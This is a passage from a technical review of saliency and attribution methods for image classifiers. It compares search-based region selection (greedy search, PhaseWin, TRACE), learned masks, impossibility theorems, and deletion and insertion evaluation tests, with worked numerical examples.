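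Training on many images should also discourage the artefacts that Fong and Vedaldi found, because the network has to produce masks that work on new photographs. Dabkowski and Gal also vary the replacement at random, so a mask cannot rely on one kind of fill. But the method again needs weights to balance the parts of the objective, and the network predicts the mask without checking that it works for the photograph in question. A user can run that check afterwards.

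### Adding one region at a time

A search can also manage without gradients by dividing the image into regions and measuring how the output changes as it selects them. For a set of regions T, the two scores in common use are

Suff(T) = p(keep(T)) and Nec(T) = 1 − p(hide(T))

where p is again the class's probability. A search can maximise the first alone or a weighted average of both, F(T) = α · Suff(T) + (1 − α) · Nec(T).

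In the earlier dog photograph, the output is 0.6 with only the head visible, 0.2 with only the body and 0.9 with both. The head has a sufficiency of 0.6 and a necessity of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so weighting the two equally gives F = 0.7. F is 0.3 for the body and 0.05 for the grass. A greedy search selects the head first, then tests each remaining region together with the head. Adding the body raises F to 0.95, while adding the grass leaves it at 0.7, so the search selects the body second.

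The separate sufficiency and necessity scores are more informative than their average, F, which can be the same for regions that affect the output differently. If either of two dogs is enough for an output of 1, each dog has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0. If both dogs are required, each has a sufficiency of 0 and a necessity of 1. F is 0.5 in both cases.

*Less Is More* (Chen et al., 2024) uses greedy search to rank image regions. With 64 regions, the search tests 64 candidates in the first step, 63 in the second, and so on, for a total of 64 × 65 / 2 = 2,080 evaluations. Scoring each candidate set both visible and hidden doubles the number of forward passes.

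They justified their method using the theory of submodular functions, for which the gain from adding a region never grows as the selected set gets larger. If such a function also never falls as the set grows, greedy selection always reaches at least 63% of the best possible value for a set of a given size. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this guarantee does not apply to the combined score.

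The reason is a symmetry in the score. With equal weights, adding the head to an empty selection changes F by half of

[p(head alone) − p(nothing)] + [p(everything) − p(everything except the head)]

Adding the head last, after all the other regions, changes F by the same amount as adding it first. So if a region's gain could never grow as more regions were selected, it would have to stay constant. Gu and colleagues consider this too restrictive to describe how visual evidence interacts. Greedy search may still work well in practice, but it needs a justification other than shrinking gains.

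### Faster searches: PhaseWin and TRACE

PhaseWin reduces the number of candidates the search retests. At the start of each phase, it scores all remaining regions and accepts the one with the largest gain. It then sets two thresholds as fixed fractions of that gain, for example 50% and 10%. The search prunes candidates below the lower threshold, retests the promising ones a few at a time, and postpones unclear cases to a later phase.

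With a fixed number of phases and a fixed window size, the computation grows in proportion to the number of regions instead of its square. Gu and colleagues prove that PhaseWin comes close to greedy search under certain conditions, including that adding evidence never lowers the output. This condition can fail in real networks. In Kelly and Chockler's ladybug photograph, restoring a few more pixels changed the label to "adolescent newt".

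Greedy search and PhaseWin both build a region one piece at a time, so they can miss a combination whose parts look unimportant separately. TRACE, which Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, introduce, tests complete sets of a fixed size. For image classification it works as follows:

1. Draw 32 random sets of 8 regions each, with every region equally likely at first.
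2. Measure the class's output when only each set is visible.
3. Take the 7 best sets and make the regions that appear in them more likely in the next draw.
4. Repeat for 5 rounds and return the best set from all 160 draws.

There are about 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 regions from 64, so the result is only the best set that TRACE tested. Whether 160 draws are enough depends on how common good sets are. If 1% of all sets reach at least 80% of the best possible output, purely random draws would have an 80% chance of finding one. If only 0.2% do, the chance falls to 27%. By the paper's estimate, learning between rounds could raise these chances to 98.5% and 57%.

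TRACE can also supply the first regions for greedy search or PhaseWin, which then rank the rest. The table gives results for ResNet-101 on photographs it classified correctly. Insertion and deletion are the network's average output as a test restores or removes regions, starting with the highest-ranked.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
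| TRACE, then greedy | 0.848 | 0.142 | 3,730 |
| Greedy | 0.841 | 0.130 | 4,080 |
| TRACE, then PhaseWin | 0.821 | 0.158 | 1,520 |
| PhaseWin | 0.804 | 0.148 | 1,750 |
| HSIC | 0.625 | 0.227 | – |
| RISE | 0.622 | 0.248 | – |
| Plain gradient | 0.466 | 0.375 | – |

The search methods score far better than the others, but their own developers made these comparisons, and Hua Zhang co-authored the papers on greedy search, PhaseWin and TRACE. Part of the lead also comes from the searches choosing regions by nearly the same quantities that the test measures.

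Starting with TRACE improved insertion slightly but made deletion worse, probably because TRACE selected its sets by sufficiency alone. This criterion does not favor regions whose removal lowers the output.

On this network, PhaseWin saved more than half of the forward passes with a modest drop in score. The drop was larger on the ResNet-101 version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, where the insertion score fell from 0.668 with greedy search to 0.569 with PhaseWin. That is hard to reconcile with the PhaseWin paper's description of the gap as small.

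A control experiment on another version of CLIP, a transformer, tested the effect of the starting regions. Over 100 photographs, greedy search scored 0.839 on insertion by itself, 0.872 when it started from TRACE's regions, and about 0.825 when it started from random ones. TRACE's choice of regions therefore mattered, but starting from random regions lowered the score only slightly, which suggests that later choices can largely make up for a poor start.

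### Training on the test itself: Ra-NEM

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (October 2026) introduces Ra-NEM, which trains a second network to rank pixels by the insertion and deletion scores themselves. The insertion score is the average output over all possible numbers of visible pixels, k:

insertion = (1/d) Σₖ p(keep the k highest-ranked pixels)

where d is the number of pixels. Choosing k at random and measuring the output once gives an estimate of this average that is correct on average, so training never needs the full curve.

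At each training step, the second network takes the CNN's internal feature maps as input and gives every pixel a score. The method adds random noise to the scores, keeps the top k pixels, and fills the rest with black, blur or noise. It runs the masked image through the CNN, whose weights stay fixed, and adjusts the second network to raise the output. A hard cut-off between kept and hidden pixels has no useful gradient, so the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth curve instead.

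Training Ra-NEM for ResNet-50 took about 12 minutes, with 10,000 images and six values of k for each image in a batch. Each map then took 0.003 seconds to produce, compared with 9.2 seconds for RISE. On insertion minus deletion over 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Ra-NEM scored 0.607 and RISE 0.568, but the paper does not report this difference as statistically significant. On VGG16, Ra-NEM came fifth with 0.395, compared with 0.532 for RISE.

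Another test measured how much of the image had to turn black before ResNet-50 changed its label. Ra-NEM's ranking required blacking out 16.8% of the image on average, compared with 24.2% for RISE and 31.3% for integrated gradients. Ra-NEM therefore has a clear advantage in finding small necessary regions on that network.

The paper suggests that Ra-NEM sometimes highlights the wrong area because it predicts the ranking without testing it on the photograph. Ra-NEM's maps also changed when the researchers randomised the CNN's weights, but this is weak evidence that the maps are faithful, because the second network takes its input from the CNN and randomising the weights changes that input too.

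The same paper may overstate the benefit of filtering noise from gradients. Its comparison for ResNet-50 lists unfiltered integrated gradients at 0.374, but that is their average over four networks. Their score on ResNet-50 alone was 0.397.

### Adding up gradient-guided changes: FAME

FAME (Zhang and Günther, May 2026) changes the image directly instead of using a mask. It adapts a method for creating adversarial images, which are altered to fool a network. FAME computes the gradient of the class score, changes the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats this 500 times. The heat map shows the size of the total change at each pixel, blurred.

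After one step, the map would be a smoothed version of the plain gradient. Each later step recomputes the gradient on the altered image. Each step changes the pixel with the largest gradient by one level out of 255, so 500 steps can alter an image a great deal.

Fong and Vedaldi use smoothness penalties and jitter to stop the optimiser from finding adversarial patterns, whereas FAME uses such a pattern as evidence to make its map. A bright area in a FAME map shows where changing pixels lowered the score efficiently, which may not be the region that drives the score in an ordinary photograph. FAME also does not measure any region's effect separately, so it is closer to the gradient methods than to sensitivity-based extraction.

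Zhang and Günther tested FAME by removing the highest-ranked pixels from 5,000 ImageNet photographs and scoring how much the networks' performance fell, with higher scores for larger falls. With 10% of the pixels removed, FAME scored 0.425 and Grad-CAM 0.267. With 30% removed, FAME's lead narrowed to 1.150 against 1.035, and with 50% removed, Grad-CAM led by 2.256 to 2.167. FAME thus seems best at finding the few most influential pixels. But the ImageNet test compared it only with Grad-CAM and its variants. Testing it against SmoothGrad or a learned mask would show more clearly what the 500 steps add. Zhang and Günther also describe FAME as relatively slow.

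### More than one smallest region

Each of these methods returns one region or one ranking, but a photograph may contain several equally good answers. In the earlier picture of several dogs, an optimiser may return any one of the dogs, depending on its starting point or random draws.

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2021) looked for these alternatives systematically in *One Explanation Is Not Enough*, using beam search, which keeps several promising sets of regions at each step, whereas a greedy search keeps only one. For many images, they found several fairly compact regions that each kept the network's confidence high. They then drew graphs showing how the confidence changes as different parts are hidden. In a user study, people who had these graphs predicted the effects of hiding regions more accurately than people who had ordinary heat maps.

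TRACE provides indirect evidence of the same problem. Gu and colleagues searched for sets of different sizes in the same 100 photographs, using the CLIP transformer. On average, only 43% of the four top-ranked regions from a search for six were also in the best set from a search for four. Chance would give about 6%, so the searches were finding related evidence, but the larger sets were not simply the smaller ones with regions added. Some of the difference probably comes from TRACE's random draws, which may miss the best set.

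A heat map gives a single ranking of image locations, so it can show the best region of every size only if each region contains the next smaller one. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* calls this condition monotonicity and describes it as unrealistic for many real networks. If the best 5% of an image lies on one dog and the best 20% spreads over two others, no single heat map can show both regions.

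More than one region of a photograph can be sufficient for the network's label. This comes from the network and the photograph, so a better optimiser would not remove it. Presenting one sufficient region as the only one is therefore a mistake. Even when a region alone keeps the label, the network may still use the rest of the image.

### Regions that mean nothing to people

The smallest sufficient region can also be unrecognisable. In *Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) studied CNNs trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They masked pixels in batches, using gradients to choose those that affected the output least. The networks still made confident predictions with 95% of each image masked, which left about 51 of its 1,024 pixels. The remaining pixels were scattered, and people could not recognise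 the object from them. On ImageNet, the sufficient pixels often included parts of the image border.

One explanation is that the search found the same kind of artefact as Fong and Vedaldi's swirls. An image with 95% of its pixels masked is far from an ordinary photograph, so the network's confidence on it may be a poor guide to how it classifies complete images. But Carter and colleagues point out that the remaining pixels keep their original values, whereas an adversarial pattern adds something new to the image.

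They also trained new networks on images that contained only the selected pixels, and these networks reached high accuracy on test images reduced in the same way. This suggests that the pixels carry real information about the classes in these collections. However, the first network's prediction guided the choice of pixels, so their positions could reveal the label even if their colours did not. The giraffe-shaped hole that Balasubramanian and Feizi describe is an obvious example of this problem.

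Overinterpretation is probably mainly a property of the networks and their training images, though the search can exaggerate it. A network that can reach its label from 51 pixels may still rely on much more of the image when given the whole photograph. Requiring a smooth mask would exclude scattered pixels from the search, which would make the map look more plausible but leave the network unchanged. By contrast, Carter and colleagues found that combining several networks, or training with randomly hidden pixels, reduced overinterpretation.

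## When gradients and region removal agree, and when they cannot

Gradients and region removal both measure how a class score responds to a change in the image. They differ in the size of the change, and a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near one point by a straight line, connects them. If rᵢ is the replacement value for pixel i, hiding region R lowers the score by approximately

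S(x) − S(hide(R)) ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ (xᵢ − rᵢ)

where the sum runs over the pixels in R. With a black replacement, the right-hand side is gradient × input added up over the region, so a single backward pass gives an estimate for every possible occlusion.

The gradient-based estimate is exact if the score changes at a constant rate while the region fades out. But hiding a region usually changes its pixels a lot, and the rate can change along the way. Suppose the score is x² for a single pixel with x = 3. The gradient is 6, so the estimated drop is 6 × 3 = 18, but hiding the pixel lowers the score by only 9, from 9 to 0. Saturation causes the opposite error, because the gradient and the estimated drop are both zero even if hiding the region removes the whole score.

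### Occlusion as an average of gradients

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, replace this approximation with an exact formula. The drop from blacking out one pixel equals the pixel's value multiplied by its average gradient while that pixel alone fades to black. The same holds for a region whose pixels fade together. Three methods therefore multiply the same pixel values by gradients taken from different images:

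- Gradient × input takes the gradient at the original photograph.
- Occlusion averages it over images in which one region fades and the rest stays as it was.
- Integrated gradients average it over images in which the whole photograph fades.

In a linear model, S = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, the gradient is wᵢ for every image, so all three methods give wᵢxᵢ. The plain gradient gives only wᵢ, which ignores the pixel's value. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts a person's capital as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar in the second investment raises the prediction more. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 and the second only $10,000.

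Occlusion and integrated gradients also agree on some curved functions. They agree when each region adds its own amount to the score regardless of what the other regions contain, because fading the rest of the photograph then does not change that amount. Gradient × input can still be wrong in this case, and so disagree with occlusion, if the score curves within a region, as with x². Occlusion and integrated gradients can disagree only when regions interact.

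Ancona and colleagues test an attribution map by comparing the sum of its values over a set of n pixels with the change in output when all n pixels are set to zero. A method passes if the two are equal. Occlusion always passes for n = 1, and integrated gradients always pass when the set contains every pixel. They prove that gradient × input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, proportional LRP and occlusion can all pass for every n only if the model is linear. A map has one number per pixel, which is too few to describe how pixels interact.

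They then measured the correlation between the two quantities on several networks, using 100 random sets of each size per input. Occlusion did best for very small sets, but its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew, and integrated gradients and DeepLIFT did better for large ones. All the methods agreed on a shallow network that classified film reviews, which behaved almost linearly. Randomly scattered pixels are a poor substitute for connected regions, so occlusion with patches may fall behind at a different set size.

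### One example for every method

A photograph with three regions makes the effect of interaction easy to calculate. Let m₁, m₂ and m₃ be 1 for a visible region and 0 for a hidden one, and let the score be min(1, m₁ + m₂), as in the earlier two-pixel example. Either of the first two regions is enough for the full score, and the third is irrelevant. With everything visible, the methods work as follows:

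- **Gradient and occlusion:** changing any region slightly, or hiding any one of them, leaves the score at 1, so both methods give 0, 0 and 0.
- **Integrated gradients:** as all three regions fade in together from 0 to 1, the first two have a gradient of 1 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second half. They get 0.5 each.
- **Shapley values:** whichever of the first two regions appears first adds 1, and the other adds 0, so each gets 0.5 on average.
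- **Linear fit with equal weights:** the average score over the eight combinations is 1 when region 1 is visible and 0.5 when it is hidden, a difference of 0.5. The same is true of region 2, and the difference for region 3 is 0.
- **RISE with half the regions kept:** each region gets the average score over the combinations in which it is visible, which is 1, 1 and 0.75.

The next table repeats the calculation for a score of m₁ × m₂, which is 1 only if both regions are visible. It also includes SmoothGrad, with a noise level of 0.5 on the values of m, and the answers an exhaustive search would find.

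| Method | Either is enough: min(1, m₁ + m₂) | Both are required: m₁ × m₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, and gradient × input | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Occlusion, one region at a time | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.08, 0.08, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Linear fit with equal weights | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
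| RISE | 1, 1, 0.75 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 |
| Smallest sufficient region | Region 1 or region 2 | Regions 1 and 2 together |
| Smallest necessary region | Regions 1 and 2 together | Region 1 or region 2 |

The methods here group by the images they use, not by whether they rely on gradients or removal. The gradient and occlusion agree with each other, and both start from the complete photograph and make one change. Integrated gradients agree with Shapley values and the linear fit, and all three average over images with much of the evidence missing.

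Neither group of methods gives a full account. Gradient and occlusion values add up to 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, although the score is 1 in both. The averaging methods' values add up correctly, but these methods give the same answer for two opposite cases. RISE's raw values differ between the cases only because the average score over all masks differs (0.75 in the first, 0.25 in the second). In both cases, RISE's values for the first two regions are 0.25 higher than its value for the irrelevant region.

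If a region scores much lower with occlusion than with integrated gradients, other regions probably repeat its evidence. If it scores much higher, its evidence probably works only in combination with other regions. This comparison can fail when a photograph contains both kinds of evidence, because the two effects may cancel out.

Gradient methods and removal methods can also disagree because they evaluate the network on different images. A score of m₁² × m₂ has the same value as m₁ × m₂ for all eight combinations of hidden and visible regions, so Shapley values, the linear fit, RISE and occlusion can't distinguish the two scores. But the scores differ when regions are partly visible, and integrated gradients give regions 1 and 2 values of 0.5 each for m₁ × m₂ but ⅔ and ⅓ for m₁² × m₂. Neither split is wrong, but the network's response to partly visible regions affects the gradient methods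 even if the question is only about regions that are fully hidden or fully visible.

### SmoothGrad and a continuous form of LIME

In one case, a gradient method and a perturbation method are exactly equal on average. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) compares SmoothGrad with C-LIME, a variant of LIME. C-LIME adds normally distributed noise to the input values instead of hiding superpixels, then fits a linear model to the outputs. It weights every noisy copy equally and does not penalize large coefficients.

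If both methods use noise with standard deviation σ, they prove that each method's expected value for input i is

cov(aᵢ, S(a)) / σ²

where a is a noisy copy of the input, and cov is the covariance, which measures how strongly the noisy value and the score rise and fall together. For the score x² at x = 3, the gradient is 2a at each noisy copy, which averages to 6. The covariance is 6σ², and dividing by σ² also gives 6. Averaging slopes over noisy copies is therefore equivalent to fitting one slope to their outputs, and the second calculation needs no access to the network's weights.

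The equality holds only for the expected values, and C-LIME needs many more copies than SmoothGrad to get close to them, because a forward pass gives a single number while a backward pass gives a gradient for every input value. For a 224 by 224 colour image, C-LIME's linear fit has 150,529 unknowns and needs at least that many copies for a unique answer, whereas SmoothGrad typically uses about 50. Agarwal and colleagues tested their results on synthetic data and on data from areas such as online shopping and finance, where inputs have far fewer features.

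The proof also does not cover ordinary LIME for images, which switches superpixels on and off and so makes large changes to the photograph rather than small ones. In the three-region example, SmoothGrad and the linear fit clearly disagree.

### LIME and integrated gradients

Ordinary LIME is closer to integrated gradients. Garreau and Mardaoui approximate a network with a linear function whose weights are the average gradients between the photograph and a copy with every superpixel replaced. With these weights, their formula for LIME's coefficients in a linear model gives the integrated gradients summed over the superpixel, with the fully replaced copy as the reference image.

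A test of this approximation compared the five superpixels that each method ranked highest in each of 1,000 images per network. The score is the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so identical lists score 1, and random lists would score about 0.05.

| Network | Images | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 |
| 4 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.81 |
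| 8 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 |
| 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 0.35 |

Agreement is far above chance in every case, but it falls as the networks become more complex. An overlap of 0.35 means that the lists share between two and three of their five superpixels. The images also differ between the two groups, so the table can't show how much of the drop comes from the networks. Even where the lists matched well, the numerical values were quite different.

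Integrated gradients needed 20 steps per image, while LIME needed 1,000 altered copies, so integrated gradients are much faster to compute when gradients are available. They fail completely for models whose output changes in jumps, such as random forests, which combine many decision trees. A random forest's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so its integrated gradients are zero, though its LIME coefficients may not be.

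### Different neighbourhoods, different answers

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) describes eight methods as versions of one procedure. Each method finds the linear model that best approximates the network over a set of altered inputs, called the neighbourhood. The loss measures the fit by comparing either the two models' outputs, using squared error, or their gradients.

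| Method | Altered images in the neighbourhood | What the linear model must match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Copies with vanishingly small noise | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | Copies with normal noise | Gradients |
| C-LIME | Copies with normal noise | Outputs |
| Gradient × input | The whole image, very slightly faded | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | The whole image, faded by any amount | Gradients |
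| Occlusion | One region changed at a time | Outputs |
| LIME | Random regions hidden, with more weight on nearly complete images | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Random regions hidden, with more weight on nearly complete and nearly empty images | Outputs |

The three-region example shows how the choice of neighbourhood affects the result. For the score min(1, m₁ + m₂), the gradient's linear model is simply the constant 1, while the equally weighted fit is 0.25 + 0.5m₁ + 0.5m₂:

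| Visible regions | True score | Gradient's linear model | Equally weighted fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Only one of them | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

The gradient's model is exact except when both regions are removed, when its error is 1. The fitted model is off by 0.25 for every combination of regions, which is the smallest maximum error any linear model can achieve across them.

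Han and colleagues prove a general version, which they call a "no free lunch" theorem. Every linear model of the network has a largest error over all inputs, and the theorem's bound is the smallest that this largest error can be. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least as big as the bound. For a linear network the bound is zero, so the theorem rules nothing out. For any other network, it makes sense to ask for the best explanation only after choosing which changes to the image matter.

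The theorem doesn't show that a method fails on neighbourhoods of practical interest, since the one where it fails may consist of bizarre images. The framework also leaves out guided back-propagation, the deconvolutional network, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and DeepLIFT, which are among the most common methods for CNNs. Han and colleagues note that LIME's original form doesn't strictly approximate the network, because its linear model takes a list of visible and hidden regions as input instead of pixel values. The linear model approximates the network combined with a particular choice of superpixels and replacement colour.

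### What Shapley values and integrated gradients cannot tell

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two popular properties of attribution methods, completeness and linearity, do not guarantee reliable information about how the network behaves on images close to the photograph. Completeness means that a map's values add up to the change in output from the reference. Linearity means that if the network is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the value it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

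The question they study is how the output changes as one feature moves a limited distance from its current value while the others stay fixed. For instance, would making a pixel brighter raise the score or lower it? Two functions of one pixel show why a complete method can't answer. Let the reference be 0 and the pixel's value 0.5:

- Function A equals the pixel's value, so it rises from 0 to 0.5.
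- Function B rises to 1 when the pixel reaches 0.25, then falls by 2 for each unit of brightness, which brings it back to 0.5.

Completeness requires the method to give the pixel 0.5 in both cases. But brightening the pixel slightly raises A and lowers B, so the 0.5 doesn't indicate the direction of the change.

The proof does this in general. For any two kinds of behaviour near the image, it constructs networks that behave in those two ways but get identical values for the feature, by adjusting what happens further away. Now take any rule that reads the map and decides between the two behaviours. Its specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all networks with the first behaviour, and its sensitivity is the same for the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

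specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Guessing by coin toss, without using the map, gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is why the result is described as no better than random guessing. The theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously, that the reference extends outside the range in question, and that the class of models includes simple piecewise linear functions. ReLU networks meet the last condition. The result also extends to groups of features, so summing over the pixels in a region does not avoid it.

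The guarantee fails in the worst case, so a map may still be informative about a particular network. Trained networks might rarely resemble the constructed ones. But Bilodeau and colleagues show that errors can be common even for very simple functions. In one family of curves with a single random coefficient, a complete and linear attribution had the opposite sign to the slope for between a quarter and half of the functions.

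Sarpong and Commey say the theorem shows that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is broader than what Bilodeau and colleagues prove. Integrated gradients satisfy completeness and linearity, but these properties don't make them reliable for determining how small changes to the input affect the output.

### What escapes the theorem

Three approaches avoid the impossibility result. The plain gradient correctly predicts the effect of sufficiently small changes, because that is what it measures. Using a linear model also works, because the common methods all recover its behaviour. The third approach is to make the change in question and run the network again.

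For repeated queries, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many are enough. Suppose a network's output can change by at most L for each unit of change in a feature, and the user wants to detect an effect of at least ε within a distance δ. With n random queries, the test never reports an effect where none exists, and it detects a real one with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a probability of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, reaching an estimated 20,000 or so for 10 pixels of a possible watermark. Swapping one specific watermark for another, as DeGrave and colleagues did with X-ray markers, takes far fewer queries because it tests one chosen change instead of searching for any change that might matter.

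A method that the theorem does not cover can still be unreliable for some questions. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten CNNs on each of three collections of small images and tested integrated gradients, SHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and a LIME variant that adds noise to pixels. They used each method to judge whether brightening a pixel would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that pixel. All the methods performed close to random guessing. On tabular data such as credit applications, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better.

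The image result is a reason not to read single pixels, but it is weaker evidence about regions. The team sampled only 10 pixels in each of 20 images per network and changed one pixel at a time by up to 10% of its range. A map could be useless for predicting the effects of these changes and still show correctly that hiding a dog's head would change the label.

Even an exact gradient may reveal very little about a network. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if the set of functions consistent with it is less complex than the set consistent with the prediction alone. They prove that gradients are uninformative if the network could be any differentiable function, because functions with the same slope at one point can still differ almost arbitrarily nearby. Gradients become informative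 if the network's gradient and curvature are known to be small, or if the explanation is guaranteed to hold for neighbouring inputs too. This is compatible with the result of Bilodeau and colleagues, who claim only that the gradient can answer questions about tiny changes. Günther and colleagues developed their theory for tabular data and leave its consequences for images to future work.

Another response is to give values to groups of features as well as single ones. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and uses it to argue for grouped attributions. In the three-region example, when regions are either fully hidden or fully visible, min(1, m₁ + m₂) equals m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂, so each region gets 1 and the pair gets −1. For m₁ × m₂, each region gets 0 and the pair gets +1. A negative value for the pair therefore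 indicates repeated evidence, and a positive value indicates evidence that works only in combination. As with covering regions in pairs, though, the number of groups grows quickly.

### How much maps disagree in practice

The median rank correlation below 0.5 that Sarpong and Commey cite comes from Krishna and colleagues, who named this the "disagreement problem". Han and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that practitioners often settle such conflicts by personal preference. In the original Grad-CAM experiments, Grad-CAM and occlusion maps also agreed only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.254.

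A low correlation between two maps doesn't show that either is wrong. In the three-region example, occlusion and integrated gradients disagree even though both follow their definitions exactly. Agreement doesn't prove that an interpretation is correct either, since the averaging methods agree in the same example but don't distinguish the two scores.

The April 2026 study by Re Depaolini and Hasson measured disagreement between the maps that a single method produced for different networks. Their masking method covered squares of 3, 17 and 65 pixels centred on each pixel in turn and averaged the drops in output. Across the six networks, agreement was moderate on average for Grad-CAM, low for LIME and close to zero for masking, except that the masking maps of the two VGG networks had a correlation of 0.35.

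These differences don't make Grad-CAM the most accurate of the three. Its maps are smooth because they are enlarged from a coarse grid, and smooth maps correlate more easily than detailed ones. Across ten versions of the same network, Grad-CAM maps had average correlations of 0.78 to 0.99, compared with 0.76 to 0.88 for LIME. But the versions shared all their convolutional layers and differed only in a small add-on, so Grad-CAM always started from identical feature maps.

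The study compared LIME and masking directly only for a combination of all 60 network versions, using a small sample of images. The two methods' maps had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.6, and Re Depaolini and Hasson concluded that LIME could not replace masking, which took hours per image. Both methods remove parts of the image, so gradients cannot explain this disagreement. LIME hid about 30% of the superpixels at a time and filled them with the image's average colour, while masking set one square at a time to zero.

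## Tests that delete or restore the highlighted pixels

If a heat map correctly ranks pixels by importance, hiding its highest-ranked pixels should change the network's output quickly, and hiding its lowest-ranked ones should change it little. Most published comparisons of heat maps use some version of this test, as do many of the scores in earlier sections. But which heat map scores best can depend on what replaces the hidden pixels, and the output may fall only because the altered image is unlike those the network was trained on.

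### The basic test

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, set out a general version of the test:

1. Divide the image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and rank them by their values in the heat map.
2. Fill the highest-ranked square with random pixel values and record how far the class score falls.
3. Fill the next square as well, and continue until 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, are gone.
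4. Average the falls over all steps and all test images.

If xₖ is the image after k squares have gone and L is the number of steps, the result for one image is

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) Σₖ [ S(x) − S(xₖ) ]

where k runs from 0 to L. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and a larger value means that the map put influential squares near the top. Samek and colleagues chose random values because they wanted to call a region relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score.

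Samek and colleagues compared the plain gradient, the deconvolutional network and LRP on 5,040 images each from ImageNet and two scene datasets, MIT Places and SUN397. LRP did best on all three, and the deconvolutional network came second. On SUN397, the gradient map did worse than a random order. The network was trained on MIT Places, so they suggest that the gradient was describing its behaviour on images unlike its training images.

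All five of the paper's authors also co-wrote the paper that introduced LRP. They reply that the test doesn't favour their method, because it doesn't use LRP's rule for preserving the total relevance. That is true, but the comparison disadvantaged the gradient in another way. Their gradient map kept only the size of each value, whereas LRP also keeps the sign. A region that counted strongly against the class therefore ranked as high in the gradient map as one that counted equally strongly for it, and hiding a region that counts against the class raises the score. The LRP rule that scored highest was also the proportional one, which is close to gradient × input when its stabilising term is small. The result is therefore weak evidence against gradients in general.

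The deconvolutional network came second even though its maps barely depend on the class, so a good result in this test doesn't show that a map explains the label.

### Deletion and insertion

The most common scores today are deletion and insertion, which Petsiuk and colleagues proposed along with RISE. Deletion hides pixels from the highest-ranked down. Insertion starts with a fully hidden image and restores pixels in the same order. Each score is the area under the curve of the class's probability against the share of pixels hidden or restored. Lower is better for deletion, and higher is better for insertion.

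The earlier photograph of a dog on grass shows how this works. Its output is 0.9 with everything visible, 0.6 with the head but not the body, 0.2 with the body but not the head, and 0 with neither. Treating the three regions as equal in size gives these scores:

| Ranking | Outputs as regions disappear | Deletion | Outputs as regions return | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, body, grass | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.07 | 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.80 |
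| Body, head, grass | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.20 | 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.67 |
| Grass, body, head | 0.9, 0.6, 0 | 0.50 | 0, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.37 |

The same ranking gets the better score on both tests here, but each test can miss mistakes that the other catches. Suppose a photograph contains two dogs and some grass, and either dog is enough for an output of 1. A map that ranks the grass above the second dog still gets a perfect insertion score of 1, because the first dog restores the output by itself. Its deletion score is 0.67, which is worse than the 0.33 for a map that ranks both dogs above the grass. If the network needs both dogs, both maps get a deletion score of 0, and only their insertion scores differ. Deletion is therefore closer to testing which regions are necessary, and insertion to testing which are sufficient.

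Deletion tests usually hide pixels with black and insertion tests usually hide them with blur, so the two scores differ in what replaces the pixels as well as in whether pixels are removed or restored. The best-scoring method often differs between the two tests. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), which used 100 ImageNet photographs, RISE scored 0.50 on insertion, while LRP and DeepLIFT both scored 0.28. On deletion, where lower is better, LRP and DeepLIFT both scored 0.014 and RISE scored 0.044.

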